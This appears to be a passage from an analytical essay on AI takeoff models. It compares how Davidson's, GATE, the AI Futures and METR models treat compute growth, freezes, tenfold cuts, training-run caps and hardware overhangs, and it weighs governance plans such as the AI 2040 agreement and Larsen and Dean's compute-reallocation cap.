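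Assuming that software improvements upgrade existing models without retraining makes the software overhang from early scaling look more dangerous than it is. A company that scaled early may have more improvements left to find, but it still has to retrain its models to use them. Having more chips doesn't necessarily make retraining faster, because the company's model is probably larger too. Retraining therefore limits the pace of takeoff whether a company scaled early or late, and narrows the difference in pace between the two cases.

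If a company scales late, a large hardware overhang could let it quickly gather enough spare chips to retrain its best model. Simulations that upgrade models without retraining them leave out this advantage, so they make late scaling look safer than it is compared with early scaling.

### Gains that come from scaling itself

In all four models, software efficiency is one number that applies equally to small and large training runs, and only research can raise it. But the scaling experiments suggest that some of the most important methods help large runs more. *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute can't represent such differences, or distinguish algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities from those that make new ones possible.

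This simplification can bias an answer about early scaling in either direction. Modelers usually set the starting rate of software progress from historical trends. If larger training runs produced some of the historical gains, the models overestimate how fast research improves software on fixed hardware. METR, for instance, starts with software improving fivefold a year. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, scaling alone could make methods appear to improve 1.7-fold a year relative to an old baseline. If that much of the fivefold figure came from scaling, research produced only a 2.9-fold improvement a year. A model that ignores this will overestimate how quickly developers would use up the software overhang, and so exaggerate the danger of leaving one.

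The models may also be biased in the opposite direction. If some undiscovered improvements would be more valuable on larger computers, early scaling increases the software overhang in a way that none of the models can represent, so they make early scaling look too safe. Because this effect seems small for most kinds of improvement, the models' overestimate of research productivity is probably the larger error.

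None of the models uses the number of near-frontier experiments as an input. Davidson and the AI Futures Project use total compute for experiments, METR uses a single figure for all compute, and GATE uses money. If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, these models overstate how much early scaling speeds up research and understate the software overhang it leaves.

The models differ in structure, so they can test different parts of the objection. GATE has no direct path from chips to experiments to better software, so its results provide little evidence for or against the objection. The AI Futures Model and METR's model have that path, but they omit the effects of better software on the supply of chips.

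| Model | Does compute enter software research? | Can labor replace compute? | Does software progress feed back into hardware or spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Yes, through experiments and AI labor | Partly | Yes, through chip design and economic growth |
| GATE (2025) | Not directly; research depends on spending | The model does not separate them | Yes, through economic growth |
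| AI Futures Model (2025, updated 2026) | Yes, through experiments, AI coders and the training that improves taste | Coding labor can raise research effort at most about 15-fold; better taste can raise it further | No |
| METR (2026) | Yes, directly and by increasing automation | Yes, without a ceiling, but only with a great deal of labor | No |

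## What the models predict when compute grows faster, stops or is cut

People have tested takeoff models by making compute grow faster than the modelers expect, freezing it, and cutting it to a tenth. In every test, takeoff is faster when developers have more compute. The tests are much less informative about a limit on compute that suddenly ends, which is what worries people who want to scale early.

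### Faster spending

Riché's own model had suggested that early investment makes takeoff faster, and in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* Riché tested this in Davidson's model. That model has one setting for how fast the share of world output spent on AI compute grows at first, and another for how fast it grows after "wake-up", when investors have realized what AI could do. Riché raised both settings, keeping them equal, and the peak speed of takeoff rose as expected.

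The test only weakly supports the objection to early scaling. It raises both settings, so companies also buy compute faster during takeoff, and the result combines the effects of early and late spending. A cleaner test would raise only the first setting. The model's low original estimate of software progress also tends to hide any software overhang that early scaling adds.

### When compute stops growing

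One of the developers of the AI Futures Model ran it with both training and experiment compute frozen from a chosen date. The run used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project.

| Growth of compute | Full automation of coding | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as expected | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |
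| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

The wait for automated coding becomes about four times as long if compute growth stops in 2027, but less than twice as long if it stops in 2029. The later stop has less effect because companies keep the chips they already have and lose only future growth. Experiment compute grows about threefold a year, so a company that stops adding compute in 2029 has up to nine times as much as one that stops in 2027. It also needs fewer further years of progress.

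The project has since moved its forecasts much earlier, so the dates in the table are too late. A stop in early 2027 would now come much closer to automation, and its effects would probably look more like those in the 2029 row. The model also leaves out how AI would speed up takeoff by helping to design and produce chips. A real freeze would block that too, so the modeler thought the run probably understated how much the 2029 stop would slow takeoff.

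#### Where the 70% comes from

The modeler also checked the result by hand. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year and human labor about twofold, and the modeler expected these rates to slow to about 2-fold and 1.5-fold by 2030 if nobody had built AGI by then. According to the project's poll of researchers, ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. For labor, the model assumes that a hundred times as many human coders would double research effort. The modeler raised this to a factor of three to allow for researchers who do more than code. The yearly gains in research effort are then

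gain from compute = 2.5^(log₁₀ of yearly compute growth) = 1.3 to 1.55

gain from labor = 3^(½ × log₁₀ of yearly labor growth) = 1.1 to 1.2

Taking 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, compute's share of the growth in research effort is

log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) ≈ 0.7

This is the same share as in the worked example, where 70% of software growth responded to faster hardware growth. Keeping the model's original factor of two for labor would raise the share to about 80%.

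If compute stops growing, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate. Software progress eventually slows to 30% as well, but this takes years because at first the company has nearly as much compute as it would have had anyway. Under the Jones law, these growth rates slow software progress to 63% of its former speed after two years, 46% after five and 34% after twelve. The average over the twelve years is 49%, close to the modeler's rough guess of half. The modeler also attributed about half of all progress to growth in training compute. If that half stops and the other half runs at half speed, total progress falls to a quarter of its original pace, which is consistent with the fourfold delay in the simulation.

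The calculation leaves out automation. AI labor would make up for some of the missing compute, but it would also make experiments scarcer relative to labor. The modeler guessed that the two effects would roughly cancel.

#### Growth in proportion to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker study a slowdown in compute growth instead of a complete stop. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI system can complete 50% of the time. The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their model leaves out researchers' labor, so halving the growth rate of training and research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

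This will hold in the future only if the time horizon depends on effective compute in the same way at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by roughly 2.8. The fit was good, but the gains flattened somewhat among the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

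They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. The model predicts that AI systems able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems have to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Allowing for the flattening lengthens the delays, for example from two years to seven for week-long tasks.

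Taken literally, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that capability would stop improving if compute stopped growing. In a version that includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts capability growth by about 45%, which implies that stopping compute growth would eventually cut it by about 90%. In the hand calculation for the AI Futures Model, software supplies half of progress and eventually slows to 30% of its original pace, so a compute freeze leaves overall progress at 15% of its original pace. This is fairly close to the roughly 10% left in the version with human researchers, although Whitfill and colleagues' model describes only the period before any software intelligence explosion.

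The agreement between the two calculations does not confirm either one, because both assume that research compute causes software progress and rely on estimates of how strongly it does so. If software improved for other reasons while compute happened to be growing, both would be wrong in the same direction.

### A tenfold cut during takeoff

A cut in compute takes effect at once because the company loses chips it was already using. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026), a list of open research questions, gives a best guess that a tenfold cut, applied equally to experiments, AI researchers and training, would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

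To get this estimate, the project's modelers stopped new algorithms from retroactively improving old training runs. They treated training as one continuous run that keeps adding to a total of effective compute, X. If T is the training compute used each year and A is the level of algorithms, then

growth rate of X = T × A / X

growth rate of A = research effort / A^β

When T is constant, X ends up growing at the same rate as A. If X grew more slowly than A, the fraction T × A / X would rise and X's growth would speed up. If X grew faster than A, the fraction would fall and X's growth would slow down.

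Now suppose two companies have reached the same X, but one has a tenth of the other's chips and progresses N times more slowly. Since its T is a tenth as large, its software must be 10/N times as efficient. Its research effort is also lower, by a factor of k, and its next improvements are harder to find because it has already found more of them. The slowdown in software progress is therefore

N = k × (10/N)^β

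which gives

N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If β is close to zero, ideas barely get harder to find and N is k, the fall in research effort. If β is very large, better software can hardly make up for lost hardware, and N approaches 10.

The next table gives N for several values of β and two values of k. The values of k are the AI Futures Model's approximate figures for today's coding labor and for unlimited coding labor.

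| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | Slowdown if research effort falls 2.5-fold | Slowdown if research effort falls 4.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 5.9 times |
| 1 | 5.0 times | 6.7 times |

A sixfold slowdown fits the right-hand column much better. For the smaller fall in research effort to produce it, β would have to be about 1.7, and software would then have improved by only about a third each year at the growth rates used in the hand calculation. The sixfold estimate therefore depends on AI labor being so plentiful that experiments are the main constraint. In the simulations, a cut two years before AI automates coding caused a smaller slowdown, of about fivefold.

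According to the project, most of its uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. If software improves quickly for a given growth in research effort, β must be small, so a cut slows takeoff less. Some new abilities may also require companies to restart training from scratch, in which case a company with a tenth of the compute would lose more time than the model predicts.

This delay is relative to a takeoff in which compute is frozen at its original level. If compute would otherwise have kept growing, cutting and then freezing it would cause a longer delay.

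#### More experiments matter more than leftover software

The formula can also be used in reverse to compare a company that scaled up early with one that didn't. If ten times the compute makes research effort 4.5 times as large and takeoff six times as fast, most of the extra speed comes from running more experiments and more AI researchers, and only a factor of about 1.3 comes from having easier improvements left to find. At the same capability, the company with fewer chips has software only about 1.7 times as efficient as the other's, because it has spent much longer training.

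This supports the objection's second claim much more than its first. The first is that early scaling leaves more improvements to find, and the second is that it lets developers find them faster. But early scaling would not usually give a developer ten times as much compute at takeoff. In the worked example with a 70% response, it gave three times as much. If ten times the compute means six times the speed, three times the compute means about 2.4 times the speed.

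Greenblatt's guess about fully automated research implied the same speedup. The match is not independent evidence, because Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, the scenario for which the AI Futures Project needed its estimate. The speedup is still likely to be too high, because each AI researcher probably needs more hardware when software is less efficient.

### Caps that last and caps that end

Developers never regain the lost compute in any of these tests. The results support the claim that a lasting cap slows takeoff, but they don't show what happens when a cap ends, which is what worries people who warn about a hardware overhang.

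AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold. First, governments lift the cap suddenly or developers find a way around it. Second, developers can then catch up with where they would have been without the cap.

Whether developers could catch up depends partly on what the cap covers. Suppose that without a cap, training hardware would add 0.7 OOM a year and software would add 1 OOM a year. The table shows where developers would stand after a three-year cap. It uses the hand calculation above to estimate software progress when research compute is frozen.

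| What stops growing for three years | Software progress (OOM) | Hardware available at once when the cap ends (OOM) | Progress still missing after developers use that hardware (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | none | none |
| Only the largest training runs | up to 3.0 | 2.1 | none, or a little |
| All training and research compute, but not chip production | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| All training and research compute, and the stock of chips | 2.2 | none | 2.9 |

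Capping only the largest training runs creates the classic hardware overhang. Researchers keep improving software in smaller experiments, manufacturers keep making chips, and developers can use over 100 times as much training compute as soon as the cap ends. They still have to train a new model, but if that takes six months, capability rises by about 3 orders of magnitude in that time, compared with the usual 0.85. If the stock of chips also stops growing, developers have no spare hardware to use, and progress resumes from roughly where the cap left it.

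Real catch-up would probably be less complete than the second and third rows suggest. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and developers under a cap would get less of each. Lower demand might lead manufacturers to build fewer chip factories. But customers already want more computing power to run existing models, so manufacturers might expand almost as quickly with a cap on training as without one.

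Suddenly lifting a cap leaves a smaller software overhang and a larger hardware overhang, the opposite of early scaling. While the cap is in place, software keeps improving and chips sit unused or serve customers. Developers therefore resume with fewer improvements left to discover but much more hardware for working through them.

#### Ending a cap during takeoff

The model of the tenfold cut also covers a cap that ends partway through takeoff. Suppose a company has been working with a tenth of its normal compute and progressing six times more slowly. When it gets the compute back, its training immediately becomes ten times as productive, so it progresses about 1.7 times (10/6) as fast as it would have at the same capability without any cap. The speedup then fades because the company has already used up some of the easier improvements.

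The cap makes the takeoff much longer overall and only slightly faster after the cap ends. If the uncapped takeoff would have lasted a year, three years under the cap would cover about half the distance, and the rest would take less than six months after the cap ends. People would have about three years to respond to the first half instead of six months, but slightly less time for the second half, which may be more dangerous.

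The penalty is much larger if chips accumulate during the cap. A company that comes out of the cap with ten times the compute it had before would finish much faster than it would have without a cap. The danger comes mainly from continuing to build chips while a cap keeps them out of research.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap that would leave a reserve of this kind. From January 2027, AI companies would spend at most 15% of their compute on research into making AI more capable, and independent auditors would check that they complied. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in such research and moves most of the difference to serving customers. Its chips would still be running, so it could return to its old share of compute for research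 almost as soon as the cap ended. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

According to AI Impacts, a cap could end suddenly if the policy expired, a court struck it down, or a government repealed it because a rival country seemed to be pulling ahead. Raising the cap in steps would reduce the risk, since developers would take up the spare hardware gradually. Replacing a fixed cap with safety audits of each large run would also reduce it.

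### Proposals to cap training runs

Even a cap that lasts becomes less effective as software improves. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the largest runs today. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as the proposal assumes, a run at the limit would match today's largest runs in capability in about four years. The proposal therefore also calls for restrictions on algorithm research, though it describes such bans as normally a bad idea.

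If much of past software progress came from larger training runs, the threefold rate is too high for the period after those runs stop growing. The next table applies some of the rates from the scaling experiments to the proposed limit.

| Assumed rate of software progress | Time until a capped run matches 10^26 FLOP with today's methods |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year, as in the proposal | 4 years |
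| Doubling every 13 months, from Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures at fixed scale | 7 years |
| 1.57-fold a year, from Patel and Han's tests of data and methods | 10 years |
| Doubling every four years, for methods since the Transformer and without better data | 27 years |

Forethought concludes that a firm cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, and that this weakens the case for restricting research. The difference between four and ten years matters. But researchers made even the slower gains while their total compute was growing, and without a cap they had no strong reason to look for methods that work in small runs.

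Scale dependence also matters when the cap ends, because a method that would help little at 10^24 FLOP could go unnoticed during the cap and become useful as soon as larger runs were legal. If its gain grew as quickly as the Transformer's did relative to the LSTM, going from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP would multiply that gain by about 33. For more typical refinements since 2017, the factor would be less than 1.5. A cap that ends suddenly could therefore leave a software overhang on top of the hardware overhang, but it would probably be large only if researchers had missed something very unusual.

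### Raising compute while holding back algorithms

In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and governments slow the use of new algorithms but let training runs grow. According to Forethought, the largest runs go from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend this plan rather than predict it, and thought superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

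One reason to prefer hardware is that secret projects can copy an algorithm but not a data center. Another is that companies could get capable systems from very large models that reason in readable text, which may be safer than more efficient models whose reasoning people can't follow.

Davidson's main objection is that the compute built up under the plan would make a very fast takeoff possible. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that total compute would be about 100 times higher by 2033, and another 100 times higher by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that began after the agreement collapsed would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

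The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The assumed factor is applied four times, so small changes in it greatly change the result. The AI Futures Project's 80% interval for the factor runs from 3.5 to 8, which would give a speedup by 2040 of between 150-fold and about 4,000-fold. The modelers also estimated the effect of a tenfold cut, not a 10,000-fold increase. More chips would not remove the delays from sequential experiments and retraining, and compressing a year of progress into a day would require avoiding nearly all of those delays.

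Even a tenfold speedup would still be serious, and the plan also creates a software overhang, because companies would publish new algorithms and the participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government or company that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once, without having to discover them. Forethought adds that if compute bottlenecks would have prevented a software intelligence explosion on today's hardware, the extra chips might make one possible.

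In the scenario, the two sides enforce the agreement through mutually assured compute destruction. Each places its data centers where the other can destroy them, so that neither can gain by breaking the agreement. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because the rival would destroy that government's chips in return and could already have copied its own new algorithms and models elsewhere.

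Scale dependence also makes algorithms harder to hold back as computers grow. If the gain from an undiscovered method grew like the Transformer's, moving from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP would multiply it by about 190. If it grew like the gain from mixture-of-experts models, the factor would be about 2.3. Nobody has measured these gains over such a range, but researchers would probably notice a method whose advantage was growing rapidly, even if governments didn't want them to.

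Kokotajlo and colleagues think scale-dependent methods partly help the plan, since a secret project with few chips would gain little from them. Such methods are much less reassuring if a government with its own large data centers breaks the agreement, because it could make full use of the methods.

Davidson tentatively prefers to start by freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could later allow more chips, whereas they would find it very hard to make companies destroy chips already built. The main drawback, in Davidson's view, is that making AI more capable through hardware is probably safer than through software. Algorithms are also more likely to leak to secret projects. The AI Futures Project is interested in a similar version of its own plan that would rely mainly on compute limits, which it thinks would be easier to enforce.

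The choice depends partly on how much software progress slows when researchers can't run large experiments, which the project lists as an open question. If it slows a lot, governments could hold it back by restricting those experiments while companies use their growing stock of chips for other work. If it slows only a little, governments would probably have to limit how many chips companies have.
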